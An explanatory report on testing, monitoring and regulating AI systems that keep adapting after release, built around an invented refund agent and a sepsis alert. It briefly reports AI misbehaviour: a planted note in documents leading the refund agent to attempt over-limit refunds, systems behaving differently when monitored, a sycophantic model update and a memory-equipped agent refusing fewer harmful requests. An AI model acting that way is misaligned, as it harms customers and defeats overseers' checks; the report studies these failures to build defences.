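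One offline approach in the survey uses templates with three parts: a condition for running the test, an input, and an oracle general enough for any situation that arises. The shop's template might apply to orders paid for partly with a gift card, with a request to return half the order as the input and a check that the refund doesn't exceed the price of the returned items as the oracle. Nobody had an example of such an order in March, but when customers start placing them, the test runs on them in an isolated copy of the system.

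In ex-vivo testing, the shop replays recorded conversations in its laboratory. This can't disturb the live service, though the shop has to protect the personal details in the records. It can show whether the mix of requests still matches that in the March tests, and whether a new version handles last week's problems. Providing an oracle is difficult because someone has to label the records first. A replay also stops working when the agent gives a new answer, because the customer's next recorded message replies to the old one.

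### Checking rules as the system runs

A monitor uses real inputs instead of choosing its own. In runtime verification, as Weyns and colleagues describe it, a program extracts information from the running system and checks it against a formally stated property. Suppose the shop's rule is that no item can be refunded twice. The monitor stores each item's state as "not refunded" or "refunded". The first refund changes the state to "refunded", and the monitor reports any later refund for that item as a violation.

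Monitoring takes much less work than proving that the agent can never pay twice, because the monitor examines only the events that happen. It checks them against a written rule, so nobody has to label anything, and the check works the same way however the agent has adapted. But it can't catch a silent failure that breaks no written rule, such as a polite refund to a customer who didn't deserve one. The shop also has to add a deadline to rules like "Every complaint eventually gets a reply", because without one the reply may still come and the monitor can never report a violation.

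The monitor can protect customers from a double payment if the shop makes every payment pass through it, because it can then block the second one. If it reads the previous day's log instead, it finds the double payment after the money has gone.

Sanity checks and contracts are simpler versions of the same idea. A sanity check tests a condition at certain points in a program, and a contract states what must be true before and after a component runs. Weyns and colleagues note that sanity checks are easy to write but give only limited evidence that a system is behaving correctly.

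### Trying out a new version on real requests

When the shop has a new version of its agent, it can run the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one. Both versions receive each customer's message, but customers see only the old version's reply. The shop can then look for crashes, delays and differences between the replies. The old version is a rough oracle, because comparing replies misses errors that both versions make and flags improvements as differences.

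Customers are safe only if the shadow version can't act. For example, a shadow agent with a working refund tool could issue refunds that the old version had refused. Shadow running also can't show how customers respond to the new version, because they never see its replies. The shadow version gets no ratings of its own, so it doesn't learn as it would in real use.

In a gradual release, a small share of customers gets the new version first, and the shop increases the share while the results look good. This exposes the new version to real reactions and limits how many people a fault can affect. The oracle is usually a set of limits on measures such as errors, complaints and refunds. Testing with a small share is slow, however. If the shop has 500 conversations a day, a 1% share gives it only five a day. To rule out a failure rate of 2% with 95% confidence, it needs 149 conversations without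 a failure, which would take 30 days at a 1% share and three days at 10%.

Silva and colleagues' survey includes Bifrost, a tool that automates stages of this kind using measurements from the live system. Bifrost assumes that old and new versions are compatible in both directions. This is a strong assumption for an agent with a memory, because switching back to the old version doesn't remove bad advice that the new version has written into a shared memory. The shop therefore has to keep an old copy of the memory as well as the old program.

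A randomised comparison, or A/B test, can show whether the new version caused a difference. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of conversations and the new one on 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a conventional test at the 5% level, the shop needs to label about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

conversations for each version. The 2,300 customers with the new version would meet about 46 failures, twice as many as with the old one. The only protection for these customers is that the shop can stop early, and it needs a test designed for early stopping to do that without raising the risk of a false alarm.

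The versions also need separate memories, or each will learn from the other's customers. And the shop has to measure something other than the ratings the agent learns from, as the A/B test of the GPT-4o update showed.

### How long does it take to notice a decline?

Suppose the shop's staff label 200 conversations a day and the agent has been failing on 1% of them. One morning the rate rises to 2%. A sequential test, which updates its evidence after every case, compares how likely each result is at the two rates. A failure is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it multiplies the evidence by 2. A success is slightly less likely, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.98/0.99. The evidence starts at 1, and the test raises an alarm when it reaches 100.

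If the rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

so the average evidence stays at 1. The evidence can therefore reach 100 in at most one run in a hundred, because otherwise the average would be higher than 1. This limit on false alarms holds however often the shop checks and however long it continues.

At 2%, the logarithm of the evidence rises with each case by an average of

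0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.00391.

It has to reach ln 100, or about 4.605, which takes an average of

4.605 / 0.00391 ≈ 1,180 cases,

or about six days. The exact average is about 5% higher, because the last failure usually takes the evidence past 100.

The staff will find about 24 failures among the 1,180 cases. But the agent handles 500 conversations a day, so over six days customers encounter about 60 failures, 30 more than at the old rate. If it also takes two weeks to learn whether a refund was right, customers encounter another 140 failures before the alarm.

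The delay depends heavily on the size of the decline. The table uses the same formula, with each test designed for the new rate.

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Labelled cases needed, on average | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | About 24,000 | Four months |
| 2% | About 1,180 | Six days |
| 5% | About 110 | Just over half a day |

These figures assume that the rise happens on the day the test starts. If the agent first spends 30 days at 1%, the evidence typically shrinks to about a hundred-millionth, and detecting the rise then takes about a month. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, which resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The average delay before it detects the rise is then at most about 1,000 cases, whenever the rise begins. The drawback is occasional false alarms, about one every 39,000 cases, or roughly two a year.

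When an agent keeps changing, an alarm reflects its average behaviour over the past several days, and the agent may have got worse or recovered since then.

### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues want monitoring in digital health to have guarantees of this kind. They call a method statistically valid if it has stated error rates, rests on assumptions set out in advance and gives reproducible results. They say clinicians often check models by hand, at irregular intervals, and look only at average performance. Even a proper test can mislead if people repeat it carelessly. A shop that runs a conventional test at the 5% level on each day's new data should expect a false alarm about once every 20 days.

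Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed and then whether the model performs worse. Averages can hide a decline in one group. Suppose customers with gift cards make up 5% of conversations, and their failure rate rises from 1% to 10% while the rate for other customers stays at 1%. The overall rate rises only to 1.45%. The shop could test each group separately, but with 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Dolin and colleagues point to procedures that control false alarms across many tests. They also suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular kinds of cases, even if the average is stable.

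All tests of performance need labels, which are scarce in medicine. Testers can choose the most informative cases to label, or use a substitute that arrives sooner, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days instead of what happens within 90. But substitutes can fail badly. If the shop counted every refund without a complaint as correct, an agent that refunded everybody would look perfect.

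The proposal, a position paper, covers only predictive models, such as those used for diagnosis or risk scores, and leaves language models and agents to later work. The statistics would also work for the shop's agent once someone had decided which refunds were wrong, but they wouldn't help make that decision.

### Tests that change with the system

A test can become wrong while the system is still working properly. Fredericks and Cheng, in *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of a network that stores copies of data on remote servers. A test checks the capacity of one server, and then part of that server's disk fails. If the network can tolerate the loss, the test will keep failing until someone changes the value it expects.

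Veritas, which Fredericks, DeVries and Cheng introduced in 2014, automatically adjusts a test's parameters to fit current conditions. It uses an evolutionary search, which tries variations of the parameters and keeps those that fit better. Utility functions, which score how well the system is meeting its goals, guide the search. Veritas's developers applied it to a smart vacuum cleaner.

To decide whether a test still fits, Fredericks and Cheng calculate

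relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected + allowance|,

where the engineer chooses the allowance to keep the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the test expects 1,000 gigabytes, the allowance is 200 and the damaged server has 900. The relevance is then 1 − 100/1,200, or about 0.92. If the engineer has set the pass mark at 0.95, the test fails and Veritas can lower the expected value to 900. A higher pass mark leads to more failures and more changes to the tests.

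Fredericks and Cheng built a larger framework, Proteus, around Veritas. Each time the system reconfigures itself, Proteus runs every test that applies to the new configuration. It sets aside most of the tests that pass, lets Veritas adjust failing ones where appropriate, and runs the remaining tests again. The cycle ends when every test passes or the system reconfigures itself again. A fault can therefore appear after Proteus has set aside the test that would have caught it. Fredericks and Cheng expect the system's own monitoring to detect such a fault and trigger a new configuration, which brings the test back. That works only if the monitoring can detect the fault without the test.

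They tried Proteus on a simulated network with broken links and lost or delayed messages. It ran fewer irrelevant tests and produced fewer false passes and false failures than hand-made test sets that never changed. This supports adapting tests over leaving them unchanged, but it doesn't show how Proteus compares with an engineer who updates the tests by hand. Silva and colleagues report that Proteus also slowed the system considerably, though it used little extra memory. The search's own settings may also significantly affect test results, so Fredericks (2018) studied one of them in *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing*.

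### Checking a model again as conditions change

For some systems, a calculation can replace part of the testing. Before release, engineers build a model of the system and derive a formula for the property they care about, leaving unknown quantities as symbols. While the system is in use, a monitor supplies their current values. Weyns and colleagues describe this as doing the computationally demanding analysis in advance so that the run-time check takes little computation.

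In the health service, let m be the failure probability of the medical analysis, a the share of cases that go to the alarm service, and f and g the failure probabilities of the alarm and drug services. A request then fails with probability

m + (1 − m)(a·f + (1 − a)·g).

With invented values of m = 0.001, a = 0.2, f = 0.01 and g = 0.005, this is about 0.7%. If emergencies rise to 60% of cases, it becomes about 0.9%. A system with a limit of 0.8% can switch to a better alarm company as soon as the mix of cases changes, instead of waiting until the extra failures affect patients.

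The oracle here is the limit, and the calculation doesn't affect the live service. But the formula holds only while the system keeps the same structure. If the service adds a second opinion from another company, engineers need a new formula, so the method works best for systems with few configurations. For systems that change more, software can estimate the probability by simulating many runs of the current model. More runs give a more accurate estimate. The software can also recheck only the components that a change affects. A third option is to verify a safe range of behaviour before release, then check in use that each change keeps the system within it.

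Each result applies to the model, so a correct proof doesn't help if the model leaves out something important, as happened with the adaptive controllers. Nobody has a formula that connects a new note in the shop agent's memory with the probability of a bad refund, so the shop has to rely on tests.

### Organising the work as a loop

Silva and colleagues propose a separate feedback loop for the tests, which runs alongside the loop of the system under test and has the same four activities. Monitoring tracks the system, its surroundings, its users and the test results. Analysis determines whether the tests need to change. Planning can add or alter test cases, oracles, the testing strategy or the monitor itself, and execution makes the changes and runs the tests. If the shop's agent wrote itself a new tool, for example, this loop would detect the tool and plan tests for it.

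The design goes well beyond existing practice. Only one of the 19 approaches changes its oracles, and none changes its monitor. All 19 follow hard-coded rules for deciding what to change. Silva and colleagues checked their proposal by surveying 19 researchers and interviewing five of them, but they did not build and test a system. One respondent warned that changing more parts of a test at once is riskier. If the shop changes the test and its oracle on the same day and the failure rate drops, it can't tell whether the agent improved.

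Xia and colleagues propose a four-step loop that gives people a larger role in testing agents based on language models. First, developers turn users' goals, legal requirements and the agent's design into an evaluation plan that puts the greatest risks first. Second, they collect test cases from existing benchmarks, experts, past failures and, where real examples are scarce, language models. Third, they evaluate the agent before and after release, including intermediate steps such as its plans and tool calls. Fourth, they use the results to adjust the running agent or redesign it, and add new failures to the test cases.

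Automatic judges handle routine cases and pass uncertain or risky ones to a person. For instance, if a medical assistant's diagnoses conflicted with guidelines more often when patients wrote in a language with little training data, the judges would send those cases to an expert. Xia and colleagues also warn that too many adjustments to a running agent can make it unstable.

The researchers tried the process on an assistant for Australian tax professionals. Tax experts helped write the test cases, and the results led to better document retrieval and stricter controls on sensitive information. But the researchers worked mainly on the stage before release and ran their pilot in a simulated environment. The case therefore supports the planning and test-writing steps but provides no evidence about the loop in real use, which sets the proposal apart from ordinary testing.

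### Can an adapting test learn to accept a decline?

A test that changes to match the system may stop measuring how well the system works. In the example of the damaged server, the expected capacity could fall from 1,000 gigabytes to 900, then to 800 and 700, with each drop seeming tolerable. Proteus is prone to this by design, because it can alter failing tests and ends its cycle when every test passes.

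Something similar can happen with a plain month-to-month comparison. Suppose the shop raises an alarm if the agent's failure rate is more than 0.2 percentage points higher than in the previous month. If the rate rises by 0.15 points every month, the alarm never sounds, although the rate goes from 1% to 2.8% within a year. Dolin and colleagues' two performance tests avoid this because their standards stay the same. One compares the system's performance with its performance before release, and the other compares it with a set minimum. If the shop set a fixed limit of 2%, its alarm would sound in the seventh month.

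Fredericks and Cheng's Proteus always runs the tests for safety, for safe fallback after a critical failure and for conditions that must hold at all times, and it never adapts them. In their network, keeping the data available is such a condition, so the software can't make that requirement easier to meet.

This works well for requirements that people can state in advance, such as the ban on double refunds. But an agent could become ruder and less careful every month without ever issuing a double refund. Fixed tests also become outdated. If the returns policy changes, a test based on the old policy would penalise the agent for following the new one.

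A sensible compromise is to let software freely propose changes to a test's inputs but require a person to approve any change to what counts as a pass. The shop can also run the old test alongside the new one for a while. If the agent passes the new test but fails the old one, someone should look at the difference before deleting the old test. These reviews take staff time, which adaptive testing was supposed to save, but they are needed only when the standard changes.

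### The state of practice

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined how organisations monitor AI after release (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). The center held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 experts from government, companies and universities, and the researchers also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted workshop comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring, and collected the problems in each.

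| Category | Question it asks | One of the reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Too few reliable right answers to compare outputs with |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
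| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Systems may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Little tracking of violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | No agreed measures of benefit |

The most basic gap, which affects all six, is the lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." A measure that works for one use may be useless for another, which makes common tools hard to build.

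Model developers and their customers also share information poorly. Organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and existing incident databases use different criteria. Privacy law may stop a company from sharing its logs.

Participants also mentioned the cost of computing and skilled staff. Asking users is cheaper, but one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The shop's sample would then over-represent customers who were refused refunds and under-represent those whose refunds the agent should not have granted.

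These findings come from expert views and published claims, so they show which problems practitioners recognise, but not how many organisations have each problem or how well any method works. For example, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, but the choice of participants and papers could also explain the difference. The evidence dates from mid-2025 or earlier, so practice may have improved since.

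The report also lists questions on which experts have not agreed, including who should monitor a system and how often. Legal duties answer part of these questions for some products. For the rest, the detection calculation at least shows the consequences of a choice. If the shop labels 20 conversations a day instead of 200, it saves nine-tenths of the work but takes about two months to notice that the failure rate has doubled. By then, customers have experienced about 590 failures, half of which would not have happened at the old rate.

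## How do approval rules treat a system that changes after approval?

A regulator approves the version of a product that it examined. Like the shop's March test, the approval rests on the assumption that people will use that version. Because products change, regulators require manufacturers to submit significant changes for review. In the US, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This works when people make the changes, because they can stop and apply first, but it doesn't suit the shop's agent, which changes its own memory 500 times a day.

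Regulators have approved some changes in advance, treated large changes as new products, or accepted only systems that don't learn in use.

### Approving changes in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of a medical device describes the changes it intends to make later and how it will check them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in each of the plan's three parts for a device that uses AI. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts.

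The first part describes each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the criteria for passing the tests in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

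The FDA wants a plan to contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Typical examples are retraining a model on new patients from the same population and accepting images from another make of scanner. The changes can't alter what the device is for.

A plan can allow a device to keep learning while it is in use. The manufacturer has to state whether software will make the changes automatically, how often the device will change, and whether all copies will change together or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests setting limits on how far the software may go. The agency calls this an evolving area and advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with it early.

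A fixed pass mark makes frequent local updates difficult. Suppose a plan lets a sepsis alert adapt to each hospital if tests show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5% of cases. Showing this takes 59 cases without a miss, and a hospital with ten cases a month would need about six months to collect them. A manufacturer that wanted weekly updates would have to reuse older cases from elsewhere, which might not reveal that the alert had learned something wrong about this hospital.

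If a change is in the plan, the manufacturer can follow the protocol, record the change and go ahead. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, as does a planned change that departs from the protocol, such as the release of a retrained model that missed its pass mark. The FDA's view is that departing from the protocol generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can seek to seize it or ask for a court order. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 version, confirms that some changes still require a new submission.

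Another rule limits gradual decline. Many US devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan for later changes, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under that plan. Updates to the earlier device therefore don't change the standard unless the FDA clears the updated version in a new submission.

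The FDA's guidance explains how plans should work, but it doesn't show how common they are. The FDA reports that most of the submissions with plans it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning, without giving the number of submissions.

### Treating a large change as a new product

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if it stays with its current user.

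According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a change is substantial if it may affect the system's compliance, as a new software architecture might, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes in how it works don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The provider must also describe them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what the description should include.

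Most of these rules have little effect yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| What the date applies to | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
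| Template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 (binding) | 2 September 2027 (voluntary) |

The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and report serious incidents. It is unclear whether these duties apply yet. The July regulation didn't postpone the articles that contain them, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* reads the law this way for products such as medical devices. But the regulation did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see which systems the duties could cover today. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives only the later dates for high-risk systems. Medical devices already have separate monitoring duties under EU device law.

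Older systems may stay exempt for longer. If a provider puts a type of system on the market before the high-risk rules apply, it can keep selling that type until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to keep an old design even when a new one would be safer. An agent that learns by filling its memory may also behave quite differently after a year, but its provider could argue that the exemption still holds because the memory's design hasn't changed.

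Under the July regulation, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system will also have to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement could require notice before the supplier replaces the model. Outside assessors may assess only the types of system for which the authorities have designated them, and the regulation lists agentic AI and systems that learn from their environment as separate specialities.

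However, many modified systems will never go to an outside assessor. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve one. A company that substantially modifies its hiring software will do the new assessment itself.

### A sepsis alert that learns from nurses

Neither set of rules covers the shop's refund agent, which isn't a medical device and doesn't perform a listed use. A more relevant example is a fictional hospital agent that learns in the same way. It warns nurses when a patient may have sepsis, and the nurses rate each warning. The agent consults the rated cases before judging the next patient. Because false alarms get poor ratings, it learns to give fewer warnings.

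Suppose the manufacturer has US and EU approval for a memory that can move the warning threshold between 15% and 25% predicted risk. Each night, the software tests the updated memory on a fixed set of cases and restores the previous memory if the new one fails. The table applies the published rules to this invented device, though a regulator might decide differently.

| What happens | Under the US plan | Under the EU rules, once they apply |
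|---|---|---|
| The memory moves the threshold from 20% to 22% and passes its test | No new submission | No new assessment |
| Poor ratings push the threshold to 30% | Outside the plan, so probably a new submission | Not determined in advance, so probably a new assessment |
| The threshold moves to 22%, but the nightly test doesn't run | A deviation, so probably a new submission | Unclear, because the provider described this change but didn't follow its own procedure |
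| The manufacturer replaces the language model | Outside the plan, so probably a new submission | Probably a new assessment |
| A new disease changes patients' symptoms | No new submission, because the device is the same | No new assessment, but monitoring should detect the problem |

In the second case, the manufacturer is supposed to apply under the rules before making the change, but the agent has already made it. The manufacturer can rely on the 25% limit only if separate code enforces it, as in the earlier example of code that blocks every refund above $200.

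The limit also covers only one effect of the memory. After several false alarms on a surgical ward, the agent might learn to ignore fever in patients recovering from operations. It could then miss real infections while its threshold stayed at 20%. The nightly test would reveal this only if the fixed set included enough such patients.

The shop could adopt the same scheme voluntarily, letting the memory influence the agent's tone and the order of its questions, but not who gets a refund. A note such as "customers with late parcels are happiest with a refund" would then need a manager's approval. But a language model reads the whole memory at once, so a note about tone may also affect its decisions about refunds.

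### Accepting only frozen models

Aviation authorities have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and do not change in service. In a roadmap from the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration treats AI that has already learned and AI that continues to learn in use as separate safety problems.

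The argument for freezing the model is that every aircraft then runs the version engineers examined. Aviation also allows so few failures that a manufacturer can't collect enough flying time to support each new version on its own.

Both agencies describe a step-by-step approach, so they may accept more kinds of learning later. A July 2026 EU regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. That requirement neither permits nor forbids learning in flight.

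Freezing a model removes one source of change, but its surroundings can still change, and the system itself may not stay the same. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer harmful requests once it had a memory, even though its parameters were fixed throughout. A rule for agents would have to freeze the memory and tools as well.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) notes that US bank regulators' guidance on managing the risks of banks' models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks can still use such systems, but without that guidance.

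### Can a regulator approve what a system hasn't learned yet?

A manufacturer can plan to retrain its model on next year's patient data, but it can't describe what an agent will learn from next month's ratings. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes therefore suits scheduled retraining much better than open-ended learning. The guidance partly addresses this problem. The FDA will weigh each device's risks and benefits, and it accepts that some changes may not suit any plan. If a system learns in use, the FDA can approve limits and a test without knowing exactly what the system will learn.

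How well a change plan protects people depends on its test. OpenAI's checks failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update because none of them measured sycophancy. A change plan with the same checks would have allowed the update too. Advance approval fixes the test when the manufacturer knows least about how the system will learn, and changing the plan later usually requires a new submission. That requirement discourages manufacturers from weakening the test, but it may also delay improvements.

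Monitoring might catch what the plan missed, but records that satisfy a legal duty don't necessarily measure how well a system works. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* makes this argument about self-driving cars. California required companies to report how far their test cars drove and how often the automated driving disengaged. But companies chose their own routes, so a low disengagement rate could be due to good automated driving or easy streets. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, and several reports may describe the same crash.

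The same problem would affect hospitals. A hospital that reports 12 missed sepsis cases among 4,000 patients has half the rate of one that reports six among 1,000, even though the higher count makes its alert seem worse. Even these rates might reflect differences in the patients, or in how carefully each hospital looked for missed cases.

The regulators largely accept these limits. California's motor vehicle department describes its reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies, and the federal road safety agency lists the weaknesses of its own data. The mistake is using the reports to rank companies. A better comparison in the same paper sets the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million driverless miles against crash rates for human drivers. This comparison needed mileage data from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, so the paper recommends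 open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

The paper's remedy is an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state what ability they want to measure, which outcome represents it, how much use the data cover, under what conditions, and what they are comparing it with. The EU, by contrast, replaced its binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, partly so that each provider could fit monitoring to its own organisation. That may produce more useful plans, but two sepsis alerts will be harder to compare if their makers count different events. For many devices there may be little to compare, since only 9% of the US approval documents reviewed earlier included a prospective surveillance study.

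### Test results that expire

Some approvals already expire. Under the AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for uses listed in the Act. A system that changes daily could become very different long before its certificate expires.

Srivastava proposes putting the limits on each piece of evidence instead. A test result would come with a record of the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory. The record would have a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It would also list the components on which the result depends and how important each one is. When a component changes, the record's owner looks up the consequence in a table:

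| How much the result depends on the component | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly | No effect | No effect | Review |

When evidence is marked "review", a person checks whether it still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a deadline, but not a new decision. If evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. A record that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change that is more than tiny, so developers can't avoid retesting by leaving the list blank.

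Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, a note planted among the documents it reads makes the agent attempt a refund above its limit. In another test, 25 forced attempts at such a refund all fail. But with only 25 attempts, the rate at which such refunds go through could still be as high as 13.7%, above the developers' maximum of 10%. The developers add a separate check on the server, and an independent reviewer sees it block all 60 further attempts. This lowers the upper bound to 6.0%, calculated slightly more strictly than by the 3/p rule. The method then permits a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests, but not a full release, because there is still no evidence from realistic use that unauthorised refunds never go through.

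A later correction to the prompt leaves all the evidence valid, while a major model update invalidates the evidence about refunds above the limit. The second result is questionable, because a new model shouldn't matter if the server check works whatever the model writes, as it is supposed to. But the example lists that evidence as critically dependent on the model, so the method relies on somebody judging each dependency correctly. Srivastava describes these dependencies as illustrative and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.

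The table also works poorly for a memory that grows one note at a time. If the shop's evidence depends critically on the memory, a person must review it after each of the day's 500 notes. If the evidence depends on the memory only somewhat, no single note has any effect, even after thousands have accumulated. Srivastava leaves this accumulation out of the method and advises organisations to set their own limit on total change.

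Such a limit could require a lot of testing. Suppose the shop's evidence expires after 3,500 new notes, which takes a week. To support a failure rate below 0.001 each time, the shop needs 2,995 test conversations without a failure every week, almost as many as it has with real customers. The result also starts to go out of date with the next note. The shop could avoid that by having the agent save new notes to a draft memory, which would replace the one in use once a week, after passing the tests. The agent would learn more slowly, but it would use only tested memory with customers.

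An expiry date alone may also come too late. Srivastava suggests that approvals for the riskiest uses last no more than 90 days, but the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off its sepsis alert less than a month after its first COVID-19 patients arrived. A condition could have worked faster, such as one that suspended reliance on the test evidence when the share of patients with a fever left the range the tests covered. For that to work, someone would have had to choose to monitor fever before the pandemic began.

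## What must still be tested before release?

Testing in use works by letting some failures happen and then correcting them. The University of Michigan's hospital could switch off its sepsis alert, and OpenAI could bring back the old GPT-4o. But some failures cause harm before anyone can respond, and others harm people who never agreed to the risk. Testing before release matters most for these failures, whether or not the system adapts.

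### Failures that can't wait for a monitor

Suppose the shop's agent gives a customer's new address to a former partner who is impersonating her. The shop may find the conversation in its logs that evening and correct the agent by morning, but it can't take the address back. The shop can absorb a wrong $40 refund. The sequential test described earlier detects a doubled failure rate after about 24 failures, which is tolerable for refunds but not for disclosed addresses.

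Other failures happen too fast for a person to stop. The X-15-3 began to break up 17 seconds after its final oscillations started, which left very little time to switch the controller off. A program can react faster, but engineers must first decide what it should react to and check before release that it reacts in time.

Rare failures can take a long time to show up in use. Suppose the agent always mishandles refund requests from the families of customers who have died, and one conversation in 10,000 involves such a request. At 500 conversations a day, the shop will wait an average of 20 days for the first one, and perhaps months before it sees a pattern. A tester who thinks of the case can try it fifty times in an afternoon. If nobody thinks of it, testing before release loses most of this advantage, because the 3/p rule requires as many conversations before release as after. Simulated conversations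 are still quicker to collect, and failures in them don't upset real families.

Another reason to test before release is that the people exposed to a system's faults may not have agreed to the risk. The A/B test described earlier would give the worse version of the agent to more than two thousand customers who only came to return something. The shop could ask for volunteers, but they may be more patient than other customers. Some people at risk aren't users, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car. Developers therefore have a duty to run the cheap tests before release, but not to remove every fault, since testers always miss some.

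### What a test in March can still establish

Some findings, especially those about what a system can do, remain valid even if the system changes. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that its new model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards. Experience might make such a model more capable but is unlikely to remove this ability, so the reason for the safeguards remains.

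Passing a test is weaker evidence that an adaptive system is safe, because the system may learn the bad behaviour later. But if the shop can talk its agent into a $500 refund in March, it knows it needs separate code to block large refunds, whatever the agent learns afterwards. That code is ordinary software, so the shop can test it as thoroughly as a tax program.

### What can random runs show about adaptation?

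A team can also test how a system adapts by running it many times under different conditions. Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, do this with scenario theory, a method from control engineering. Each test is a whole run in which the system adapts to changing conditions. The tester draws the conditions at random, scores each run and records the worst score. The theory then gives an upper limit on how often future runs will score worse than that.

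Take the worst fraction ε of all possible runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of the n test runs falls in that fraction is

(1 − ε)ⁿ = β.

With enough test runs, the probability is at least 1 − β that one or more will score among the worst fraction ε of all possible runs. The tester can then claim, with confidence 1 − β, that no more than a fraction ε of future runs will score worse than the worst run in the test. The required number of runs comes from the earlier formula for tests without a failure, with "worse than the worst run so far" in place of "failure". The tester doesn't need to know how the scores are distributed or how many configurations the system has.

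Mandrioli and Maggio tried the method on a simulated health service much like the one that Weyns and Iftikhar describe. The software gives each provider a weight and sends more requests to providers with higher weights. A provider's weight rises by 50 after a success and falls by 50 after a failure. The tests varied the number and type of requests and the availability and reliability of the providers. The score was the average number of attempts needed to complete a request, so the best possible score was 1.

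A typical run needed about 1.45 attempts per request, and the worst of 500 runs needed 2.081. For ε = 0.02, β is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Mandrioli and Maggio could therefore say, with 99.996% confidence, that at least 98% of runs would average no more than 2.081 attempts per request. The first 250 runs had the same worst score but alone would support only 99.36% confidence.

An older method, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the worst scores, and its estimate depended on how many scores the researchers used. The estimated chance of a run averaging more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92% with the 100 worst scores and 0.37% with the 25 worst.

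The scenario result guarantees only an average over a run, so a single patient's request may still need many more attempts. It also sets no limit on how bad the remaining 2% of runs can be.

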